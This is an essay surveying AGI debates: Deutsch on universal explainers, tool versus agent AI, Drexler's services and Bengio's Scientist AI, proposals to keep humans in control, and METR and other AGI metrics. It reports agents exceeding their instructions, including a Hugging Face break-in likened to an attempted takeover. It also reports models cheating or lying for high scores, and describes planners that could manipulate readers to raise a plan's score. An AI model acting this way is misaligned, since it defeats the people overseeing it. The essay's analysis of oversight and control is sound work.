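He nevertheless thinks that a machine creator is possible, and that it would have no advantage in kind over people. Put together from his essay, his book *The Beginning of Infinity* and his interviews, the argument runs roughly as follows:

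1. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
2. It can also simulate any physical object, including a brain. Some program must therefore be able to think as people do, so AGI is possible.
3. The human brain is itself a universal computer. People can therefore carry out any computation that an AGI can, subject only to limits of speed and memory.
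4. Anything that one mind can explain, every mind able to create explanations could come to understand.
5. A machine that creates explanations therefore has the same reach as people do, and is a person.

The first two steps are fairly standard, although Pinker doubts that a simulated brain would necessarily feel anything. The third is acceptable if people may use pencil and paper. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, which is not a theorem of computer science.

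The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies in a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. He argues that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can supply both. If they lack something else, then Rees is claiming that the world can't be explained, which Deutsch considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural. This doesn't follow, because the world could be explicable to some possible minds but not to ours without anything supernatural about it. Deutsch himself calls it a "guess" that every thinking machine would be a general-purpose explainer, and grants that there could conceivably be other levels of universality.

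One participant in the forum discussion objected that carrying out a computation isn't the same as understanding it. A person with unlimited paper and time could work out a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, without knowing what the result meant. Another participant replied that the quoted passages are about explanation, not computation. That is a fair reading of Deutsch, but it means that the mathematics of computers, the most solid part of his case, doesn't support the fourth step.

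### Creativity and obedience

Deutsch argues that if a machine creator would be a person, making it compute for others would be slavery. He sees a slave revolt as the most plausible route to an AI catastrophe, and proposes giving AGIs full rights and membership of an open society. Pinker thinks people would do better to build AIs as tools.

Deutsch and Pinker disagreed about whether a creative machine could be obedient. Deutsch imagined a machine built in 1900 to find new ways of generating electricity. If its designers had ruled out topics that seemed irrelevant, such as the properties of the uranium atom, it would never have discovered nuclear power. Pinker accepted that such a machine needs unrestricted knowledge, but asked why it needs unrestricted goals. He said it could search for a new cure without wanting to get up and walk around. Deutsch replied that a creative system always faces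 conflicting goals, such as pursuing steam or solar energy, and must be able to change its values to choose between them.

Pinker's argument is stronger here. The example shows that the machine must be free to give up on steam, which is a means, but not that it must be free to lose interest in electricity. When Pinker described a powerful machine that was content to serve, Deutsch said he wouldn't call it general. That answer makes his claim true by definition, since no obedient system, however inventive, could then qualify.

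### Speed, memory and numbers

Even if Deutsch is right that people could think anything an AGI could, how long they would take may matter a great deal. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine WIRED, makes this objection to arguments from universal computation in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). He points out that all computers are equivalent only if one ignores time and memory. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs at least 100 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token, a fragment of a word. A person doing one operation a second with a pencil, without sleeping, would need more than 3,000 years to produce the same token.

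Deutsch answers that people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking, as they have done since the invention of writing. Patel, in *David Deutsch*, a 2022 interview, doubted that anybody could expand the brain's speed and memory so easily. Owning a fast computer is more like having a fast colleague than like thinking fast. One forum commenter argued that when Einstein worked with a pencil, the important results had to return to his brain before he could reason further with them. To match an AGI properly, people might need brain-connected hardware that nobody has built yet. Deutsch claims that technology can close the gap but doesn't say when, so an AGI might have a long head start.

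Deutsch also replies that copying would be costly for an AGI, because it would have to share its possessions with the copy, including the hardware to run it on. That is true, but the cost may be affordable. OpenAI could pay for about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, whereas no mathematician could have bought copies of herself at any price.

Differences among people suggest that universality is a poor guide to what someone will achieve. Patel cited a survey in which more than a fifth of Americans couldn't do tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said that, apart from cases of brain damage, they could learn such things in principle. They lacked the right ideas and a strong enough wish to acquire them, like an acquaintance of his who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it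 enough to study. If he is right, one person can found a field that another person with the same unlimited potential never hears of. Machines could likewise be people in Deutsch's sense and still achieve far more than humans do.

No experiment could refute Deutsch's broadest thesis, that all interesting problems are soluble, which he told Patel is philosophical. His judgement of present AI is more open to refutation. In the same interview he predicted that nothing less than an AGI could have had the idea that a smartphone would be worth making. Although he wrote in 2019 that there can be no fixed criterion for thinking, he has since accepted a test. According to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him about a future GPT-8 on 24 September 2025. Deutsch agreed that he would be convinced if the model solved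 quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

A model that solved a problem assigned by a company wouldn't pass this test, however famous the problem, because for Deutsch thinking is mainly a matter of choosing one's motivations. The explanation would be hard to assess because language models are very good at writing plausible accounts of why somebody did something, so a judge would also need records of the model's work.

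### Ranking minds on one scale

Kelly mainly objects that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He argues that intelligence has no single scale, and that nobody can correctly rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla on one. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do. He expects artificial minds to be similarly uneven, because engineers can't optimise everything at once and a machine that does every job will do none of them best. He notes that machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut people, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

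A ranking doesn't need a single scale, as the comparison of a jumbo jet with a person showed. Kelly is betting that no machine will ever be at least as good as people at everything. Developments since 2017 count against part of that bet, because one general model now translates, writes software and proves theorems, jobs for which engineers would once have built separate programs. Good's argument also requires much less than superiority at everything, since a machine that was very bad at some tasks could still design better machines than people do.

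Kelly's view also fits the idea of a new kind of creator better than Deutsch's does. Deutsch thinks all thinkers must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way, while Kelly thinks minds made of different materials will think differently, and that this will be AI's chief asset. He writes that inventors who wanted to fly studied flapping wings but ended up with propellers and fixed wings, a way of flying that didn't exist in biology.

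The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the word "superhuman" for another reason. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she recounts asking the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She argues that an AI may be superhuman in speed or accuracy without being more than human, and that people who confuse the two will come to undervalue themselves. Her claim concerns what a system is, so no exam result or scientific discovery could count against it. The claim does not imply that AI is any safer. Vallor agrees with Bengio that it is dangerous to put powerful and unpredictable systems in charge of critical infrastructure. A power grid run by such a system could fail whether or not the system has an inner life.

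## Whether powerful AI can be kept as a tool by choice

Power grid operators could use a very capable AI without putting it in charge. The AI would recommend which power stations to run, and the operators would decide whether to follow the advice. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people could use even AGI this way. He was criticising the Singularity Institute for assuming that any AGI would be an agent, and his objection started much of the debate over Tool AI.

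### Showing a plan and carrying it out

In the passage that *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps. The program scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then shows the user the best one. A driver who doesn't like it can change the settings and get another. Google Maps is far better at planning routes than Karnofsky, but it has no reason to trick him, because it isn't trying to get him to take any particular road.

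Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. A tool then displays the action and its likely consequences, while an agent carries it out. He had sketched such a tool in a discussion with the programmer Jaan Tallinn. It goes through the possible actions, predicts the outcome of each and scores the outcomes by what the user asked for. The last line of the program reports the action with the best score. Replacing that line with an instruction to carry out the action would turn the tool into an agent, so Karnofsky thought programmers could simply choose not to make that change.

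Because nearly all existing software could run as a tool, he thought this should be "our default picture of how AGI will work". He also saw a practical advantage in letting people read a plan, ask what it would do to the economy or the climate, and adjust the program if the answer looked bad. In a later exchange he added that once a program had reliably produced safe plans, "more automation may be called for", which made his tool partly a way of testing an AI before trusting it to act.

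Karnofsky answered several objections in advance. One was that a program might need more data to score its plans, and that collecting data can be risky. He replied that a tool would treat its data as fixed and, if it needed more, explain what it proposed to collect and why. He also argued that an AI that improved itself could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a new tool. He took more seriously the possibility that somebody in a race for power might build an agent to get ahead of rivals. But he thought such a person would ignore safety research anyway, so the right response was security measures to stop people from launching dangerous agents.

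### What a display can hide

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied that a safe tool is easy to describe in English but very hard to program. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), he pointed out that even Google Maps has to take shortcuts because it can't check every route, and that a general planner would have to take many more. His example was the Rubik's Cube. Mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and people needed another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. They did this by studying the puzzle's structure and inventing new methods. An AI that did better than people on such problems would also have to do original research and write its own programs, which is much riskier than scoring a list of roads.

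Displaying the result is hard too. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommended moving a pawn, the full reason would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. An AI might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and its users might be unable to check even that the protein would fold as predicted. They would have to trust the answer without checking it or ask for a simpler one.

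Suppose the designers reward an AI for simple and accurate answers. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks the AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI says that he will soon die and that nothing can be done, and he ends his life in despair. His death gets rid of the disease at no cost, and the prediction is accurate because he believed it. The AI's answer affected the world through the person who read it, without a robot.

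Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools versus agents* that writing a good summary of a plan is nearly the whole problem. A disastrous plan would be a long list of ordinary steps, such as funding a laboratory or emailing a politician, and people could judge it only by the AI's own account of where the steps led. He also noted that a plan achieves nothing if people abandon it halfway. A program that ranks plans by results will therefore favour those that people won't want to stop, whether because they are good or because they are seductive.

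Some participants in the discussion of Armstrong's post pointed out that this depends on what the program scores. Suppose plan A would be worth 100 points if people carried it out and plan B 60, but people would accept A only 10% of the time and B 90% of the time. A program that scores each plan as if people will adopt it ranks A first. A program that scores the expected results of its own answer gives A 10 points and B 54, so it recommends B. This second program could also raise A's score to 90 by describing A so persuasively that people accepted it 90% of the time, whereas manipulating readers would not raise any plan's score in the first program.

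Karnofsky could therefore insist on the first kind of scoring. That would remove one incentive to deceive, but it wouldn't make a long plan understandable. It also depends on programmers being able to determine what an AI is scoring, which they can do far less well with a neural network, whose rules come out of training, than with Google Maps, whose rules they wrote.

### The price of a human reviewer

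Even a perfectly safe tool might lose to an agent in the market. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that people don't really want advice, such as the best way to drive somewhere; they want to be at their destination. Gwern's more precise argument uses Amdahl's law, under which steps that have to happen in order limit the gain from adding agents. A human reviewer similarly limits the gain from a faster AI.

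Suppose an AI takes 30 minutes to draft a contract and a lawyer takes another 30 to review it. If the AI becomes ten times faster, each contract takes 33 minutes instead of 60, so the work goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the AI drafted instantly, the review would still take 30 minutes, so the pace could at most double. If review took up only a tenth of the original total time, the pace could rise at most tenfold.

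The same arithmetic shows why the temptation to remove the lawyer grows as the AI improves:

| Time the AI needs | Time with the lawyer | Gain in pace from removing the lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 2 times |
| 3 minutes | 33 minutes | 11 times |
| 18 seconds | 30.3 minutes | 101 times |

With the slowest AI, a firm that keeps its lawyer works at half the pace of one that doesn't, which it might survive if its contracts are better. With the fastest AI, it works at about a hundredth of the pace. Gwern adds that the AI can replace the lawyer without being better at everything, because a large advantage in speed or cost can make up for worse judgement. People can also get worse at reviewing through lack of practice. In chess, people who worked with computers eventually lost games through their own mistakes.

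But the argument is much stronger for some kinds of work than others. High-frequency traders, Gwern's example, compete over tiny fractions of a second, so any human review is ruinous. But if experts at a drug company spend a month checking an AI's proposal before a ten-year clinical trial, removing them saves less than 1% of the time. The law firm could also hire ten lawyers to review ten contracts at once. Each contract would still take half an hour, but the firm would finish ten times as many. Hiring more reviewers costs money, though, and Gwern notes that the US Air Force struggled to hire enough pilots to oversee its drones and that there were signs of the overseers becoming rubber stamps.

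### Whether acting makes an AI cleverer

Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose to only give advice, so it can do whatever a tool can, and it can do more when acting would help. Gwern adds that this requires the agent to have enough data to learn when acting is useless.

A program that can choose what to learn from may need far less data. Suppose it has to find the point on a scale where safe doses of a chemical become harmful, to within a thousandth of the scale's length. It would need results for about a thousand randomly chosen doses, but only ten if it could choose each dose itself, testing the middle of the remaining range and discarding half each time. Some skills are practically impossible to learn without trying. For example, a program that only studies a record of a robot arm's random movements will find almost no successful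 grips to imitate.

AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human Go games. According to Gwern, this made it as good as a professional, and playing against itself then made it superhuman, partly because it could explore positions that people had never reached. Its successor learned entirely by playing itself.

However, Gwern uses "action" very broadly, to include a network's choice of which part of an image to examine or how long to work on a question. These choices can make a system cleverer without giving it any power outside the computer. AlphaGo had to play to learn, but its owners could have used the finished program only to suggest moves. The argument is stronger evidence that good training involves acting than that the trained system must be free to act.

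The argument about intelligence is stronger when the AI needs information from outside the computer. An AI that designs new materials has to find out how they behave, and if people run every experiment for it, it will learn more slowly than an AI with its own laboratory. The disadvantage in this case is again one of speed, so the question is how much delay people are willing to accept.

### Newer ways to leave something out

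In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that people could have general intelligence without building a general agent. He imagined a growing collection of AI services that each do a task, such as translating or designing a circuit. One service would develop new ones. Together, the services could eventually do anything an AGI could, but no single system would need to pursue goals across all those tasks.

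Drexler separated recursive self-improvement from the idea of an AI that rewrites itself. One AI service might suggest better training methods, another might test them, and people might decide what to build with the results. He thought people could guide and monitor such research from outside its fastest loop. A laboratory can decide which products to release without having a person approve every experiment. He also argued that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. A company might need a million lines of code checked today, but it only occasionally has to decide whether to enter a new market, so it loses little by letting people deliberate over that decision.

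Drexler didn't think this would make AI safe. His report warns that the same services could help people build dangerous agents and that the conditions for avoiding "emergent agent-like behaviors" need more study. The approach is also weak in practice because customers often want somebody to connect the services for them. If a company links a planner, a programmer and a purchasing system and lets them run without review, it has built something very like the agent Drexler wanted to do without.

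In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use these theories to answer questions with probabilities. Unlike Karnofsky's tool, which looks for the best way to achieve what its user wants, a Scientist AI would only estimate what is true, for instance how likely a drug is to damage the liver.

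Bengio also wants to use such a system to prevent AI agents from causing harm. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if it was too high. The limit would have to be very strict. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each carries an independent one-in-10,000 risk of serious harm, the chance of at least one such harm that day is about 63%. The system would also need to assess the combined effect of actions, since a series of individually harmless purchases could supply a weapons laboratory.

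Removing goals from an AI doesn't stop somebody else from putting them back. A short program could query a Scientist AI for the probability that each of a thousand actions would make the program's owner rich, carry out the most promising one, and repeat. Participants in the original discussion of Karnofsky's proposal similarly argued that people can use tools to build agents.

Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* that people should not build AI systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. They could still build a brilliant general system that only answers questions, or an expert driverless car that can only drive. He proposes legal limits on the computing power that developers may use, and strict liability for those who combine the three traits. Of these writers, he is the most explicit that leaving something out has to be a rule for everyone.

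The plan is difficult because some of the traits are easier to add than others. Making a narrow system general may take years of research, but somebody can make a general model much more autonomous by adding software that lets it use a computer and keep working. A rule about training wouldn't cover this change, so governments would also have to regulate how people use models they already have. That would be hardest for models whose weights anybody can download.

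### What companies built

Karnofsky's prediction held up at first. The early chatbots were general systems that displayed an answer, and people decided what to do with it. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a forum discussion from April 2023, one participant credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing generative AI. But the participant thought Gwern was proving right, because companies were trying to turn these models into agents as fast as possible. By 2026, agents could work on mathematics or software for days.

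Neither writer was quite right about how capable AI would work. Karnofsky had expected a program with a readable list of options and scores, but a language model's answer comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read in that way. Gwern had expected systems that learn by acting to outdo those that learn from fixed data. Instead, models first gained general ability by learning to predict a fixed collection of text, and training by trial and error later made them more capable. Gwern later added that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, could imitate agents very well although it had learned only to predict text. This blurred the distinction between tools and agents, which both writers had treated as fairly clear, because a model that can describe what a determined hacker would do next needs only access to a computer to start doing it.

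Yudkowsky's warnings have a mixed record. He was right that people would struggle to check answers they couldn't have found themselves. But several participants in the 2023 discussion noticed that chatbots understood requests much better than older arguments about AI had led them to expect. One of those arguments described a machine that floods a room because somebody told it to fill a cauldron, whereas ChatGPT generally understood what people meant, including what they left unsaid. Others replied that an AI with common sense about requests could still deceive people or seek power.

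Later incidents support the second group more than the first, because agents have exceeded their instructions without misunderstanding them. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) that OpenAI had by then published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. In his November lectures, which appear in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the AI researcher Paul Christiano said that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat or lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thought the Hugging Face break-in had unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't see people as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

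A tool that could only display text might have told a person how to break into Hugging Face, but it couldn't have done so itself, so the incidents support Karnofsky's claim that tools are safer. They also count against his expectation that developers would keep to tools until they had good reason to trust their systems, because OpenAI gave its agents the means to act while it was still learning how they behaved.

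### The "silent consensus"

In autumn 2026 the debate moved from single systems to whole societies. Dean Ball, who had helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies, joined OpenAI that year to lead a team called Strategic Futures (Axios, *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). Ball writes in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) that his team is asking how to restructure free society so that it preserves individual rights and agency. On 22 October he gave a lecture at Harvard, and OpenAI later published a version on its website as *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views were the author's and not necessarily the company's.

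Ball asks readers to imagine a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and decide where to invest, all better than people can, even people who use AI. If human managers only slow the company down, they have a powerful incentive to give up control. When this happens throughout the economy, markets may come to serve machines as much as people. Ball says that many people in the technology industry expect this future, and expect people to lose their primacy, but rarely say so. He calls this belief the "silent consensus".

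This is Gwern's economic argument on a much larger scale, and it has the same limits. The managers slow the company down only if their decisions take up a significant share of its time. A board might take a week to choose an investment, and that delay would matter greatly to a firm that could otherwise reinvest its profits every hour, but hardly at all to one that is waiting three years for a factory. Competition would therefore push people out of some businesses long before others. This could happen even if nobody wanted it, because a manager who hates the idea may still give up one decision after another when each delay loses the company customers.

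Ball argued in a lecture that people should keep control of AI, according to *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile account in The Harvard Salient. His reason was that people built civilisation, so the conversation should remain a human one even if AI systems join it. The article reports that he favoured agreements and incentives to keep companies from building the most dangerous systems, and was willing to consider restricting knowledge about AI to a trusted few. The Harvard Salient objects that this could give a handful of companies a monopoly, leaving most people with no more control than they would have under AI.

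In *Handing over humanity*, the biotechnology writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) criticises a more hopeful version of this future, sometimes called "handoverism". Its supporters expect humanity to survive and live comfortably while a benevolent AI decides where civilisation goes. Teslo describes an employee of a large AI company who told her that this wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed and that it was still better than everybody dying. This is an anecdote about one person, although Teslo reports that she met the attitude often. Elon Musk has said something similar in public, and Wisdom of Crowds' *Remainder Humanism* quotes his prediction that in the long term AI, not humans, is "gonna be in charge".

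Teslo also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's if people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. An AI that really was wiser and kinder than any government would presumably make better decisions. Teslo asks how anybody could establish that it was wiser and kinder, and where most people would get a chance to consent.

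Her first question raises a serious problem because a handover may be impossible to test. Karnofsky's tool could make a thousand proposals, and people could reject the bad ones and learn from them. But people would have to judge an AI before giving it permanent control, based on how it behaved without that control, and they couldn't take the power back if they were wrong. A trial period that people could really end would be safer, but they would not yet have handed over control.

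### OpenAI's proposed limit

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed restricting how capable AI becomes. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) attributes OpenAI's statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, to them. The statement proposes limiting how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. It also proposes that developers be required to show they have adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

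Altman and Brockman argue that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. This goes further than the usual worry about machines with bad goals. Similarly, a patient may rightly trust a doctor whose reasoning she can't follow, but she isn't really directing the treatment. Altman and Brockman say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

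OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by **perplexity**, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. If a model typically gives one chance in four to the token that actually comes next, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that the logarithm of OpenAI's scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to less than 2.3. Skill in mathematics and hacking emerged during this seemingly small drop.

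On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to cross a perplexity limit until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he didn't specify the limit, how to measure it or who would verify it. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, and that Microsoft's AI chief said different companies' scores aren't directly comparable.

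Perplexity also directly measures only one of Aguirre's three traits. A model that waits for questions and an agent that runs for a month can have the same weights and therefore the same perplexity. A limit on the score could therefore slow the growth of intelligence without keeping AI a tool. It also might not prevent what Ball fears, since his imagined company needs systems that are better at business than people using AI, and these might stay well within any limit meant for systems beyond human understanding. OpenAI does say that developers should use other evaluations too, and that the first threshold should depend on whether people can monitor a model, which has more to do with control than the score does.

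OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety, at a "real competitive cost". This shows that a leading company can choose to slow down, which contradicts the most fatalistic version of Gwern's argument. But the competitive disadvantage is also why a company might not slow down for long by itself, and OpenAI gives it as a reason for shared standards.

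### Amodei's answer and the missing plan

Axios reported that rival executives were pushing back against a view they considered common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was absurd to suggest that he favoured this. In a reply quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, he compared rule by AI to dictatorship, whose defenders have claimed since ancient times that it makes faster and better decisions than democracy. Even if that were true, he wrote, people should never trade self-determination for efficiency.

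Amodei distinguishes governing from doing a task. He is willing to let AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole program without help, although he thinks some of this automation should go slowly to protect jobs. He is more cautious about AI that builds AI. Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for its model Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

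His distinction is sensible but may be hard to maintain. An AI that recommends how a city should spend its budget is doing a task. If the council accepts every recommendation because no councillor can find fault with any of them, the AI is governing in practice, though nobody voted for the change. It would still be a tool by Karnofsky's definition, but not by the stricter one, because nobody would really be judging its results.

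Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei has consistently opposed handing over government, but asks what democratic control of a superintelligence would mean in practice. He makes the same complaint about the whole industry. The alignment researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak also reject handover, and Barak hopes that trustworthy AI systems could monitor untrustworthy ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz says this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. He sums up the companies' position as "The Plan is No Plan". In *AI #195*, from November, he invited any company with a better plan to share it.

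Mowshowitz argues that every known alternative to handover is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. That would also require every capable developer to hold back, so it doesn't avoid the problem of competition. But it may be easier to check than a promise of human control. Inspectors could find and measure the huge data centres that the largest training runs need, while they couldn't tell from a manager's signature whether the manager had understood the AI's proposal.

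## How the distance from today's assistants to AGI and superintelligence is measured

A limit on how intelligent AI may become, like the one OpenAI proposed in November 2026, requires a way to measure how far AI has already come. Analysts have devised several measures, based on how well a system performs, how much people leave to it, what its work is worth, or how long a job it can finish. The same model can be close to AGI on one measure and far from it on another. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, is a useful test case because it is among the strongest models available to the public.

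### Levels of performance and levels of control

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", which ranks AI systems against skilled adults. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe it, a general system is "Competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everybody. "Emerging", the level below Competent, is for systems about as good as an unskilled person. The chatbots of 2024 were only Emerging AGI. Narrow systems have levels too, and AlphaGo was a Virtuoso at Go.

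On this scale, AGI arrives in stages. ChatGPT already counted as a weak form of AGI, though most people who use the term probably mean something like Competent or Expert. Superhuman is roughly what other writers call superintelligence. The percentiles are less exact than they look, because someone has to choose the tasks and find the skilled adults. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, finds that the scale needs more detail on how percentiles translate into levels. It also notes that the choice of benchmarks remains tied to the laboratory that wrote the scale, which builds some of the systems being measured.

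According to *Defining AI Agents*, Morris and colleagues' scale measures what a system can do, not how it does it. Deutsch or Margaryan could therefore accept that a model was Superhuman on this scale and still deny that it was thinking or acting. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object instead that the scale divides systems only into "narrow" and "general". A driverless car has to cope with far more situations than a chess engine, but both count as narrow.

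"Levels of AGI" rates autonomy separately from performance, on a scale that runs from AI as a tool, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an agent. People could therefore use even a system with Expert-level performance purely as a tool.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a decision for developers and names its five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Suppose a user asks an agent to help her research generative AI's effect on the American economy since 2022. As an operator, she plans the work and finds the reports, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises what she opens. As a collaborator, she edits the agent's plan, shares out the tasks and can take over any of them. As a consultant (a role that Google DeepMind's scale gives to the AI), she can comment on the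 findings and ask for changes, but can't take control of the work. As an approver, she has even less to do, and as an observer she mostly watches.

The same model can operate at any of the autonomy levels that Feng and colleagues define, so reaching the top level isn't the same as reaching AGI. An agent that can only use a calculator is highly autonomous in this sense if it runs all day unsupervised. The levels can also mislead anyone who wants people to stay in charge, because the user can be another AI. An agent that takes every instruction from a second AI is at the lowest level, even if no person is directing the second AI.

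Aguirre's definition sets a threshold because it requires high generality and intelligence as well as autonomy. A model that is already general and intelligent enough could cross the threshold with more autonomy alone.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten mental abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, vision and memory, each worth 10% of an "AGI score". The list is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up from decades of human intelligence testing.

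GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. Both models got zero for storing new long-term memories.

That zero lowers a model's total by only ten points, which understates how much it matters. A model with full marks in everything else would score 90% and still be unable to remember the next day what it had learned. Many employers would prefer somebody who scored 70% in every component. Adding up the marks lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, whereas most jobs require several abilities at once. If Hendrycks and co-authors had multiplied the marks instead, GPT-5's total would have been zero.

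The score also has a ceiling. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so a model that proves the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't score any higher in that subject. A ceiling makes sense when measuring how closely AI resembles an educated adult, but it means the score can't measure progress towards superintelligence.

### Measuring AGI in money

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists other economic definitions. One, reportedly agreed on by Microsoft and OpenAI, is an AI that generates $100 billion in profits. Another, from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, is growth of 10% a year in the world economy. At that rate the economy would double in about seven years, compared with more than twenty at the usual rate of about 3%.

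The profit test is the weaker of the two. Apple makes around $100 billion a year, mostly by selling phones, so a company could pass with a popular product that was far from AGI. Growth of 10% would be much harder to explain without an extraordinary new source of labour. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption takes decades, AI could be able to do most jobs long before growth reached 10%.

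METR has also proposed a measure based on cost, the **expenditure horizon**, which is the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. The AI would achieve more with a smaller budget, and the person would achieve more with a larger one. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. METR then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster.

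The human figure is very uncertain, and the models are older than Fable 5.2. Still, this is one of the few measures that would show when an AI had become worth using for long projects as well as quick jobs.

### How METR measures the length of a task

METR is much better known for its **time horizon**, the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. Task length means the time a human expert needs. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, though the agent may finish in twenty minutes.

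METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures an agent by its time horizon, the length of task at which it has a 50% chance of success. To set each task's length, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt it, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another four, the task counts as two hours long. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR checks for cheating and fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the agent's chance of success for each length of task.

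The curve can be written roughly as p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is eight hours and b is 1. The agent then succeeds 80% of the time on two-hour tasks, but reaches 99% only on tasks shorter than five minutes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to the headline numbers because a system that fails half the time isn't reliable. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result. It expects the trend at 99% to look like the trends at 50% and 80%, which are very similar.

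A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

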